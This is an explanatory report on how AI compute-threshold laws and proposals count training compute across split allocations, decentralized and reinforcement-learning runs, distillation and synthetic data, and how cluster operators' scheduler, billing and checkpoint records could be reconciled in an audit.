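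Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute and a twentieth of the EU threshold. The threshold is the more relevant comparison for a regulator. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for training over the internet has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, and one more year at that rate would bring it to roughly the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Catching up with the frontier would take about five and a half years if internet and frontier training both kept growing at their current rates, and Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies will assemble enough chips to do so this decade.

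Companies that own large data centres have less reason to train over the public internet, but they may link their own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first.

### Where one run becomes hard to define

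In all the cases so far, many chips contribute to one set of weights. Reinforcement learning complicates this because many of the chips never calculate a correction to the weights. The model generates several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the training chips adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Other chips can generate the answers with a copy of the model that is a few training steps old.

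INTELLECT-2, a model from the company Prime Intellect, was trained in this way on more than 800 machines. According to Epoch AI, the machines generating answers used four times as much compute as the ones updating the weights, so a total for the updating machines alone would cover a fifth of the compute. The model learned from those answers, so "all the computation that produces one set of weights" should include the machines that generated them, regardless of what a particular law counts.

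Branches create the opposite risk, of counting the same work twice. Suppose the developer of the sample run also trains a second model from the day 20 checkpoint, using another 8,192 chips for 10 days. The second model's training compute is 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, of which 5.7 × 10^24 comes from the shared first 20 days. Adding the two models' totals gives 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the chips performed only 1.9 × 10^25. Both figures are correct, but the first adds up the compute each model needed, so it includes the shared 20 days twice, while the second counts only the work the chips did.

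If the developer then averaged the two models' weights, the merged model would have two parents and a training compute of 1.9 × 10^25. DiLoCo does much the same thing at the end of every round. It would be odd to treat groups that merge every hour as one run and groups that merge once, after a month, as unrelated, because in both cases the final weights depend on everything that went into the merge.

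Abandoned attempts are harder to classify. The 88 lost steps in Google's demonstration had no effect on the final model. Covenant-72B also involved unused work, because a validator chose which participants' updates to include in each round, and the organisers kept slightly more participants active than they needed so they could replace any who dropped out.

The amounts can be larger when a developer returns to an earlier checkpoint. If the sample run went badly between days 20 and 30 and the developer repeated those ten days from the day-20 checkpoint, the chips would do an extra 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The failed attempt should not count toward the compute that went into the model, but it has to appear in the account of what the chips did. Otherwise, a developer could explain away any undeclared work as a failure. If the developer later used the failed version to write training data for another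 model, the failed attempt would count toward the new model's total.

### Choosing a marker

An auditor needs a marker to decide which allocations to add together. The obvious candidates are the job number, the set of chips, the network connection and the model's lineage, meaning the chain of checkpoints and earlier models it descends from. INTELLECT-2 is a useful test case because it is as hard to classify by lineage as by the other three markers.

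| Marker | Sample run | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Job number | One total or three, depending on how the developer booked it | Training job found, with a fifth of the compute |
| Set of chips | Three sets, possibly with no chips shared between the first and third | No fixed set |
| Network connection | No link between allocations at different times | Linked only by the public internet |
| Model lineage | One total of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Complete only if it also records who generated the training data |

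Job numbers identify a training run well when one program controls the whole run, as with Gemma. In Google's failure demonstration, the job kept its identity while one slice's worker was replaced. But a job number is only an administrative label. If the developer of the sample run resumes it under a new booking, the number changes even though the model and the remaining work stay the same.

The set of chips is a worse marker of a single run. It would have failed completely for Pluralis-8B, whose 330 machines joined and left throughout a 40-day run. It also links unrelated work, because chips that leave one developer's job soon start on another's.

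Network connections can help identify chips working together at a given moment, but an auditor has to choose which connections to count. Counting only the fast links would split the Gemma run into 16 parts, while including the data-centre network could join every job in the building. The auditor would need to know what the traffic was for, which is a separate problem. Even perfect traffic records wouldn't connect the sample run's first and third allocations, because the third began ten days after the first ended.

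Model lineage handles that gap easily, because each allocation begins with the weights the previous one saved. It also handles changes of chip type, separate sites, branches and merges, provided that the auditor counts each stretch of training once. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, because a record of weights alone would trace INTELLECT-2 back to QwQ-32B, the existing model Prime Intellect started from, but would miss the machines that generated the answers used in training. The record therefore has to name the jobs that generated training data as well as the checkpoints.

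Lineage also has no natural end point. Lidin and colleagues released Covenant-72B's intermediate checkpoints, so anyone can continue training from one. A student who does so for an afternoon gets a model trained with up to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, almost all of it used by other people. That total is accurate for the model, but it is a poor basis for holding the student responsible for all of the compute. A rule that uses lineage must therefore also define whose compute counts towards whose duties.

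Despite these problems, lineage is the best of the four because it follows what passes from one allocation to the next. For the sample run, it would show that three allocations belong together, but the auditor would still need the job and chip records to find how much compute each one used.

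## What do reporting rules count: a model, a run, a cluster or a customer?

Every compute threshold that is now law applies to a model or, in South Korea, to an AI system. None of these laws mentions allocations, slices or job numbers, so a developer that trains one model in three bookings still compares the combined total with the threshold. American orders and proposals have also used other units: one training run, the speed of a computing cluster, and a cloud provider's business with a foreign customer. The same work can be reportable under one of these units but not under another.

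| Law | Unit | Threshold (FLOP) | Earlier and later training | Who reports | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model | Over 10^25 | Added, with synthetic data | Provider | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing the model will |
| California SB 53 | Model | Over 10^26 | Original run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Developer | At release; the largest also send risk summaries every three months |
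| New York RAISE Act | Model | Over 10^26 | Probably as in California | Developer | At release, from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Model | Over 10^26 | Probably as in California | Developer | Before release; the largest publish safety frameworks from January 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | System | 10^26 or more | Cumulative, with no list of stages | Operator | After taking the required safety measures |

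The sample run, at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, exceeds only the EU threshold, so a run ten times larger is a better test of the other laws. The larger run uses 81,920 accelerators for 20 days (5.7 × 10^25 FLOP), 61,440 for 10 days (2.1 × 10^25 FLOP) and 81,920 for another 30 days (8.5 × 10^25 FLOP). The total is 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, but again no single allocation reaches those laws' threshold.

### The European Union

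Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Because the total is cumulative, it doesn't matter when or where an allocation ran, or how many chips it had. According to Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, the total includes computation used for activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

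The Commission's July 2025 guidelines make it hard for a developer to restart the count by renaming a model after further training. They treat the model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run, and they count any later development by the same company, or on its behalf, as part of the same model, even after release. The guidelines also use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as one sign that a model is general-purpose.

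The Act requires the provider to report, meaning the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market. The two-week notice period can start before training ends, so its start date can depend on the provider's plans. If the sample run's developer honestly planned to stop on day 30, at 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and then decided to train for another 30 days, the two weeks would start when it made that decision.

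Regulators may still catch a dangerous model even if its compute total is wrong. Harned points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that Article 51 also allows them to classify a model by its capabilities, using benchmarks and other technical tools. A provider can also present evidence that a model over the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk.

The guidelines also partly settle whose compute counts towards whose duties. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The student who trains Covenant-72B for an afternoon would therefore have no duties as a provider. But a second company that took over the sample model on day 30 and ran the third allocation itself would become the provider, because its 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP is more than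 all the original training used.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to the law's text, as reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack, that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

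This wording works well for the larger run because the sum includes the compute whether the third allocation continues the original run or modifies the model that the second produced.

The definition of a frontier developer is harder to apply. It covers a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" more than the threshold amount of compute on it. Including intended use helps, because the developer of the larger run then counts as a frontier developer from the start rather than from day 38. But the phrase also seems to require that the compute be that person's own.

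Suppose one company performed the larger run's first two allocations, a total of 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and another company bought the checkpoint and performed the third. The finished model would be a frontier model, at 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither company would have used more than 10^26. On a literal reading of California's law, the model would have no frontier developer. A court might well treat two companies that planned the handover together as one developer, but somebody would have to prove the plan. The law counts affiliates' revenue in its test for large developers, but its definition of a frontier developer has no similar wording for affiliates' compute.

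California's regulators may never see a model's compute total. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main duties, and telling the state how much compute a model took is not one of them. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report and report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments. Crossing the threshold triggers a notice in the EU, but in California a developer that miscounts and thinks it is under 10^26 publishes nothing, and the state has no figure to check.

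New York and Illinois have laws much like California's. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed his state's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and Mondaq, a legal news site, says it was modelled on California's. All three laws set the threshold at 10^26 and cover any developer whose models people in the state can use. Whether a law applies therefore doesn't depend on where the chips are, even when a run moves between data centres. Mondaq reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

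The states differ more on incident reporting than on how they count compute. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, or 24 if lives are at risk. New York also sets 72 hours, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The comparison mistakenly describes the American thresholds as measured in floating-point operations per second, a unit of speed, when they are based on total operations.

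### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also refers to cumulative training compute. Its safety duties apply to AI systems that reach a level the government sets by decree, currently 10^26 FLOP. Under the decree, the system must also use the most advanced technology and pose broad and serious risks to people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The larger run would meet the compute condition, but that alone wouldn't trigger the duties.

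The operator has to assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, then send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act doesn't list which stages of training count, but the word "cumulative" is hard to reconcile with counting each allocation separately.

Using a system as the unit raises a question that the other laws mostly avoid, which is how to count a product that combines several models, each below the threshold. Harned describes an experiment in which researchers linked six openly available models and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on one automated benchmark, and he considers it unclear how compute thresholds would apply to such a combination. If one product combined two models of 8 × 10^25 FLOP each, both would fall under 10^26 in a rule about models, but a rule about systems could plausibly treat them as one system at 1.6 × 10^26.

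### Fine-tuning, synthetic data and distillation

The EU and California both explicitly count fine-tuning. Only the EU clearly counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is text or other material that one model produces to train another. California's list covers the original run and changes to the model, and generating data doesn't obviously fit either category. According to Epoch AI, Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, did not count compute used to generate synthetic data.

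Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can put a model over a reporting threshold. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which is an extreme case. If a model took 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and generating its data took another quarter as much, the total would be 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI's published totals leave out synthetic data generation, so a model listed at slightly under 10^25 FLOP may still exceed the EU threshold.

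It is harder to decide what to count in distillation, where a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Three amounts of compute could count: the student's training, the teacher's generation of examples for the student, and the teacher's own training. Epoch AI says current policies typically count only the student's training. In the EU, the compute used to generate the examples probably counts as well, because they are much like synthetic data. Recital 111 does not clearly include the teacher's own training.

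Harned describes a company that trains a teacher model with more than 10^25 FLOP, never offers it in the EU, and uses it to make a nearly as capable student model with less than 10^25 FLOP. If the larger sample model were the teacher, the uncounted compute would be 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, many times the student's total. Harned notes that the Commission could still classify the student by its capabilities.

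New York's legislature addressed distillation more directly in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The state later amended the Act to bring it closer to California's, whose list does not mention distillation.

Epoch AI criticizes the usual sum of pre-training and post-training compute for what it omits, and also for treating every operation as equally valuable when some are far more valuable than others. It compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a version of OpenAI's o1 that had extra training in step-by-step reasoning and more time to think about each answer. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on hard competition mathematics. Epoch AI thinks that the extra training probably took less than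 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same compute for more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing.

These estimates are partly guesswork because OpenAI hasn't said whether o1 started from GPT-4o. Some of the gain also comes from the longer thinking time. But the general point seems right, and Epoch AI expects it to become more important as reasoning training takes up more of the total. The usual sum also omits the models that score answers during reinforcement learning, which can take a lot of compute to train and run.

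Epoch AI wrote the piece with members of the policy team at Google DeepMind, which has to comply with these rules. It suggests better measures of compute, more testing of capabilities, and possibly rules for whole organisations, but doesn't argue for abandoning thresholds. Weighting each operation by its effect on capability would in principle answer the objection, but Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody understands those effects well enough to choose the weights. An auditor can at least compare an unweighted sum with records of chip use, because it counts operations that the chips performed.

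### Two federal proposals

Congress has not passed a compute threshold. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, would set one at 10^26. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, reports that the bill grew out of a broader discussion draft whose definition of a frontier model largely matched those in the state laws.

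The bill adds up compute much as California does, including the original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification". But elsewhere it defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Those changes may involve no training, so the phrase adds less to the total than California's "material modifications". The bill's definition of a frontier developer also leaves out California's reference to compute that the person "has used", which probably makes the definition easier to apply when two companies train the same model in turn.

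Most of the duties would fall on developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. They would have to publish a safety framework within 90 days of first qualifying or within a year of the bill becoming law, whichever was later. A company would therefore start reporting when it became large enough, and would not have to file a separate notice each time a model crossed 10^26.

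Anthropic (2026) proposes a lower figure in its policy framework, which would regulate developers of models that need more than 10^25 training FLOP if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The framework doesn't define training FLOP. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft was based on the earlier framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

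David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is too low. In October he wrote that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He repeated the objection on 30 November. The threshold is about a hundredth of the compute used to train leading models, and he argued that small developers would struggle with costs that large ones could afford, according to the EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

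Sacks is right that many models would cross the line, but it is less clear that many companies would, because the framework also has a financial test. Harned cites an estimate by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, that 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million to $10 million. At that price the sample run would cost $11 million to $16 million, and a company could pay for about 60 such runs before spending $1 billion. Clark's figure dates from 2024 and leaves out much research spending, but the gap between the cost of one run and $1 billion is wide. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) likewise describes the framework's rules as applying only to the largest developers. Sacks's worry would be more serious if the bill loosened the financial test, or if many start-ups began earning $500 million a year from AI.

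Safety advocates, by contrast, say the draft is too weak, mostly on enforcement. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises it for letting evaluators certify themselves and for making it very hard to block a dangerous model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic defends the draft, saying it would give the government power to block dangerous releases and to require independent evaluation. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has since promised revisions.

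Hashim reports that the draft bill would override state frontier laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. If the final bill also left "training FLOP" undefined, Congress would lower the threshold tenfold and remove California's list of what counts toward the total. A model near 10^25 FLOP could then fall above or below the threshold depending on the definition used.

### The rescinded executive order

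Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025, had three tests with different units.

The model test was like the ones in today's state laws. Companies had to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It didn't matter where the model was trained or on how many chips. The larger run would have exceeded the threshold.

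A separate test covered computing clusters, whether or not anyone was using them to train a large model. A company had to report a cluster's location and total computing power if the cluster met all of these conditions:

- its machines were physically together in a single data centre;
- data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them, directly or through other machines;
- its theoretical maximum speed was 10^20 FLOP/s for training AI.

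A cluster would need 100,000 accelerators that each peak at 10^15 FLOP/s to reach the limit of 10^20 FLOP/s. The larger run uses at most 81,920, with a combined peak of 8.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is under the limit. The run still passes 10^26 FLOP on day 38. A cluster with a peak of exactly 10^20 FLOP/s and 40% utilisation would take about 29 days to do the same work. The speed limit can therefore apply to a fast run but not to a slightly slower one, even when both produce the same model.

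If the same network connected another 18,080 accelerators in the building, the cluster would meet the limit even if they were all working on other jobs. Counting every connected chip made the test fairly robust to reconfigurable hardware within one site, because moving chips from one slice to another does not change the cluster's total speed while the data-centre network still connects them. But the order would have given each data centre a separate total, even when a company trained one model in more than one of them, as Google did with Gemini 2.5.

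The order didn't specify a number format for the speed threshold either. A single TPU 8t pod exceeds the threshold at its peak 4-bit speed, but an operator could have argued that its speed "for training AI" was lower.

The cloud-customer test combined the other two. Under it, the Commerce Department was to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to report when a foreign customer used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department wrote a better definition, a model qualified if it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that met the co-location, networking and speed conditions. The larger run used enough compute, but even if a foreign customer had performed all of it on one provider's cluster of 81,920 accelerators, the provider would have had nothing to report because the cluster was too slow.

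The order's cloud-customer test applied the 10^26 threshold only to work on such a cluster. The model test had no such condition, so an American company training the same model would have had to report it with or without a qualifying cluster. Harned writes that the threshold applied only to work on a qualifying cluster, which is true only of the cloud-customer test.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed regulations to carry out the order's reporting rules for models and clusters. American companies would have had to report quarterly if they had carried out a qualifying activity or planned to do so within six months. For clusters, the department dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, so two buildings with fast enough links could have counted as one cluster. It raised the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and kept the limit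 of 10^20 FLOP/s. Low-communication training would still have fallen outside the test, since Google DeepMind's links between four regions ran at only 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

The proposal also changed the model test to cover any "training run" of more than 10^26 operations. It defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning. The larger run as a whole and each of its three allocations all fit that definition, and it doesn't specify which of them to measure. The department never finalized the proposal.

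The table applies each test to both runs, assuming that one company does all the training and that each cluster contains only the chips in use.

| Test | Are the three allocations added? | Sample run | Run ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Over | Over |
| California, New York and Illinois | Yes, if New York and Illinois follow California | Under | Over |
| South Korea | Yes | Under | Over, if the system meets the other conditions |
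| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | Under | Over |
| Anthropic's framework | Probably | Over, if the developer is large enough | Over, if the developer is large enough |
| 2023 order, model | Yes | Under | Over |
| 2023 order, cluster | No, it measures speed | Under | Under |
| 2023 order, cloud customer | Only on a qualifying cluster | Under | Under |
| 2024 proposal, training run | Unclear | Under | Over only if the allocations form one run |
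| 2024 proposal, cluster | No, it measures speed | Under | Under |

The co-location test outlasted the order in at least one bill. A 2024 Senate bill on GovInfo defines a covered data centre as a set of "physically co-located machines" with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. California's SB 1047, an earlier bill that never became law, used the order's figures for networking and speed but, as Harned notes, did not require the machines to be in a single data centre.

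SB 1047 would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power. CSIS points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to model developers. A cloud provider may hold complete records of all three allocations, but neither law requires it to add them up or report them.

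## Can the operator's own records be added up into one total?

An operator that hosted a whole run can usually calculate the total compute from its own records. It knows which chips each job had and for how long, and can multiply those chip-hours by peak speed and utilisation. The difficulty is that many of the records omit utilisation, and only the developer's checkpoints reliably link a job to a model.

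### What the records contain

Every change of allocation goes through software, and it can leave traces in several places.

| Record | Who holds it | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | Operator of the cluster | Which machines a job had, and when | Which model the job trained |
| Switch settings | Operator of the cluster | Which cubes were connected | What the chips computed |
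| Chip telemetry | Operator, and often the developer for its own jobs | Whether chips were healthy and, in some systems, how busy | Which model the work was for |
| Billing | Cloud provider and customer | How many accelerator-hours the customer paid for | How much of that time went into training |
| Checkpoint history | Developer | Which saved weights each job started from, and how far training had got | What else the chips did |

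A company that trains on its own chips holds all the records in the table, except that it may have no billing records for the hours it used. When a developer rents the chips, the provider has the hardware records and the developer has the checkpoints, so both must cooperate to compare them. The chip's manufacturer usually has none of these records because it doesn't track chips after selling them.

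On Google's TPU v4, an auditor could check some of the operator's records against each other. Borg, the scheduler, chooses the cubes for each job, and the Pod Manager connects them. Zu and colleagues explain that the Pod Manager runs on its own servers, independently of Borg. A slice of several cubes can't start until Borg has assigned the cubes and the Pod Manager has connected them, so both programs should have a record of it. They also work from a shared database of the racks, cubes and cables in each pod, which an auditor could use as an inventory.

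The switch settings would be a poor way to count jobs. A job smaller than a cube doesn't use the switches. The Pod Manager also skips any connection already in place, so a job that took over the same cubes in the same shape might start without moving any mirrors. Zu and colleagues plotted switch changes against newly admitted jobs in one pod over two months. More jobs normally meant more changes, but a single long job could also cause many changes as Borg moved it away from failures.

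The monitoring program on each TPU v4 machine checks the four chips, their 24 one-way links and their connections to the host for faults. It can confirm that a chip was healthy on a given day, but it doesn't count the operations the chip performed. To count them, the operator needs performance measurements from the job itself or, less precisely, the chip's power use.

### Google's accounting for its own runs

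Google already adds up chip time across changing allocations, because idle chips cost it money. It calculated that the chips were computing for 93.4% of the Gemini 2.5 run, so it must have tracked both available time and computing time, even as slices dropped out and returned.

Google's percentage is good evidence that the bookkeeping is feasible for a company that controls the chips, the scheduler and the training program. It is weaker evidence that an outsider could do the same, since Google calculated it itself. The percentage measures the share of time spent computing, however slowly the chips ran. To get a total, an auditor would need the chip-hours behind the percentage and the utilisation during the active periods.

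### Reconciling the sample run

The scheduler log records the number of accelerators in each allocation and how many days they were allocated, from which the auditor can calculate accelerator-hours. Each accelerator peaks at 10^15 FLOP/s, so the auditor can then calculate the compute of each allocation for any given level of utilisation.

| Allocation | Accelerator-hours (millions) | FLOP at 100% | FLOP at 50% | FLOP at 40% | FLOP at 20% |
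|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.9 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 7.1 × 10^24 | 5.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Second | 1.5 | 5.3 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Third | 5.9 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| Whole run | 11.3 | 4.1 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 8.1 × 10^24 |

The figures at 100% utilisation are upper limits that no real job reaches. They are useful because calculating them requires only the job's hours, chip type and number format. At 20% utilisation, the same hours give a total below the EU threshold.

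Hours alone can still be enough to decide many cases. With accelerators of this speed, 10^25 FLOP takes at least 2.8 million accelerator-hours, so a customer who used fewer cannot have crossed the threshold on them. At the usual 30 to 50% utilisation, it takes between 5.6 and 9.3 million. The whole run, at 11.3 million, is well above that range. The third allocation is within it, so nobody could tell from its hours whether it crossed the threshold by itself.

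The checkpoints can replace the assumed utilisation with a calculated one. Suppose that the checkpoints from the end of each allocation record 4.7, 6.5 and 13.6 trillion tokens processed so far. The model has 200 billion weights, so each token takes about 1.2 × 10^12 operations. The auditor can then calculate:

**implied utilisation = (6 × weights × tokens) ÷ (number of accelerators × peak speed × time)**

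For the first allocation, this is 5.6 × 10^24 divided by 1.4 × 10^25, or about 40%. The other two are also about 40%. The developer's and operator's records now support each other, and an allocation missing from either would be easy to notice. For example, if the scheduler log left out the second allocation, the checkpoints would show 1.8 trillion tokens with no hardware to account for them.

An odd result also gives the auditor something specific to investigate. If the developer claimed to have processed only 6.8 trillion tokens, the total would be 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, under the threshold, but the implied utilisation would be 20%. The claim could be honest, because a badly tuned job can be very slow. It's also possible that tokens are missing from the count or that the chips were doing other work. Telemetry from the days in question might well show which explanation is right.

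#### Reserved and repeated work

Billing can overstate compute when a customer pays for chips that aren't training. In the second allocation, the sample run lost 2,048 accelerators for ten days. If the customer's booking still covered all 8,192, the invoice would show 11.8 million accelerator-hours for the whole run instead of 11.3 million. At 40% utilisation, that would give 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, about 4% too high. Spare chips that a customer reserves in case of breakdowns have the same effect.

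When a run restarts from a checkpoint, the work the chips did after that checkpoint is lost and doesn't contribute to the final model. If the sample run's machines held four accelerators each and failed as often as TPU v4 machines, the run would have about 94 failures in 60 days. With a checkpoint every hour and no warning before a failure, each failure would waste half an hour of training on average. That adds up to 47 hours, or about 3% of the run. The token count leaves this work out, so the implied utilisation would be slightly lower than the chips' real utilisation.

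Both errors are well within the 30% accuracy that the European Commission asks for. They would matter for a model within a few percent of the threshold, but for the sample run they matter much less than getting the utilisation right.

#### Number formats

Choosing the wrong number format can cause a much larger error. Suppose the sample run's accelerators peak at 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit numbers. If they spent half their time on each format, at 40% of that format's peak, they would perform 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. An auditor who used the 16-bit peak throughout would calculate 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a third too low.

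Scheduler and billing records may not include the number format, because it isn't needed to assign chips or bill for them. The best source is the developer's training settings. An auditor without them should calculate a ceiling using the chip's fastest format. Here, that would double the ceiling to 8.1 × 10^25 operations and halve the minimum number of accelerator-hours needed to cross the threshold, to 1.4 million.

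The token method avoids this problem because the number of operations per token doesn't depend on the format. It can also expose the mistake. In the mixed-format example, dividing the token-based total by the 16-bit ceiling would give an implied utilisation of 60%. That figure is possible, since Google has reported about 60% for a language model on TPU v4, but it is unusual enough that an auditor would ask about the format.

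#### Double counting and shared chips

The same hour of work may appear in several records. A Multislice job and each of its slices have their own identifiers, so adding the job's hours to those of its slices would count the same work twice. The safest method is to build the total from individual chips or cubes, counting each one only once at any moment. Google's permanent cube identifiers would allow this on TPU v4, but the chip numbers would not, because each job assigns its own.

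When two jobs share a chip, the operator has to divide each chip-hour between them. Otherwise, an Nvidia GPU split into seven instances could be recorded as running for seven GPU-hours in one hour. In reinforcement learning, chips may alternate between generating answers and updating the weights. If both tasks serve the same model, the whole hour counts toward that model's total. If the chips also answer customers' questions between training steps, the operator needs measurements of how long each task took.

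The operator can then compare its allocations with the total accelerator-hours its hardware could have supplied. A pod with 9,216 of the sample run's accelerators, the same number as in an Ironwood pod, would have 13.3 million accelerator-hours available in 60 days. The run accounts for 85% of them. The other 2.0 million hours must have gone to other jobs, repairs, spares or idle time. Even if all of them were undeclared training on the same model at 40% utilisation, they would add only 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total to 1.9 × 10^25. So an operator with a complete inventory can put an upper limit on the compute missing from an incomplete job log.

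### A twice-yearly audit of cloud providers

Avellar and Grunewald propose making this kind of calculation a routine check, which they call a compute provisioning audit. It is one of ten methods they describe for enforcing American export controls on AI chips, and they chose methods that could be ready within about a year.

The cloud provider would do nearly all the work. For each customer, it would collect allocation logs, billing or usage records and, where available, measurements of utilisation or power. Twice a year, it would check its calculations against the accelerator-hours billed, then report each customer's total in FLOP to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, or to an accredited auditor. Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting the audit to customers who use more than a set number of GPU-hours in a quarter, in places where the risk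 of prohibited uses is high.

The audit was designed for a possible rule on how much compute foreign cloud providers could sell to customers outside the United States. The customer's total is the right quantity for that rule, but for a threshold on individual models it is only an upper limit on the compute the customer could have put into any one model using that provider.

Periodic reports can also split a run that crosses a model threshold. If a six-month period ended on day 30 of the sample run, one report would include 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the next would include 8.5 × 10^24. Neither would exceed 10^25 unless the customer had also run other jobs. An auditor would have to add the two figures and know that both came from training the same model. The reports could also arrive late. A 60-day run that started on the first day of a period would finish about four months before the provider had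 to report it, while the EU's deadline for notice is two weeks.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit's effectiveness as medium, which means that it gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade it. They also rate it as relatively invasive, and as novel because nobody yet uses it for export controls or other verification. These ratings are their judgements, not test results. The medium rating seems fair, because the comparison with billing would catch a provider that accidentally dropped a job from its total, but the provider supplies both sets of figures and could falsify both. A customer could also divide its work between providers, which is why Avellar and Grunewald want providers to share information.

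American export rules were described in July 2026 as not directly regulating cloud access, but they have since changed. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, BIS issued a rule on 16 November that requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to compute equivalent to more than about 760 H100s.

That limit applies to capacity, so a provider can check it without adding up jobs. It would also restrict total compute indirectly, since 760 H100s at 40% utilisation would take about 385 days to perform 10^25 FLOP. But the rule doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects clarification. A capacity limit also doesn't measure how much compute a particular model took to train.

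### Logging every workload

A provisioning audit produces a total for each customer. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more detailed account, in which AI companies would log all their work and publish how they divide their compute. They want companies to slow AI development by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable, and to let rivals and the public verify that they have done so. The procedure has six steps:

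1. The company logs every workload in GPU-hours, along with its user, type of chip and time window. Depending on the workload, it also records the code, data or model involved.
2. It converts the hours on different chips to a single unit, such as "H100-equivalents".
3. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the workloads by whether they help to make AI more capable.
4. The company estimates its idle compute, including spares, downtime and new racks that haven't started work.
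5. It publishes the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve.
6. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and development and 19% for serving customers, while 7% is idle. Publishing only those shares would not reveal whether any model had crossed a threshold. But the log used to calculate them would contain much of the information an auditor needs to determine that.

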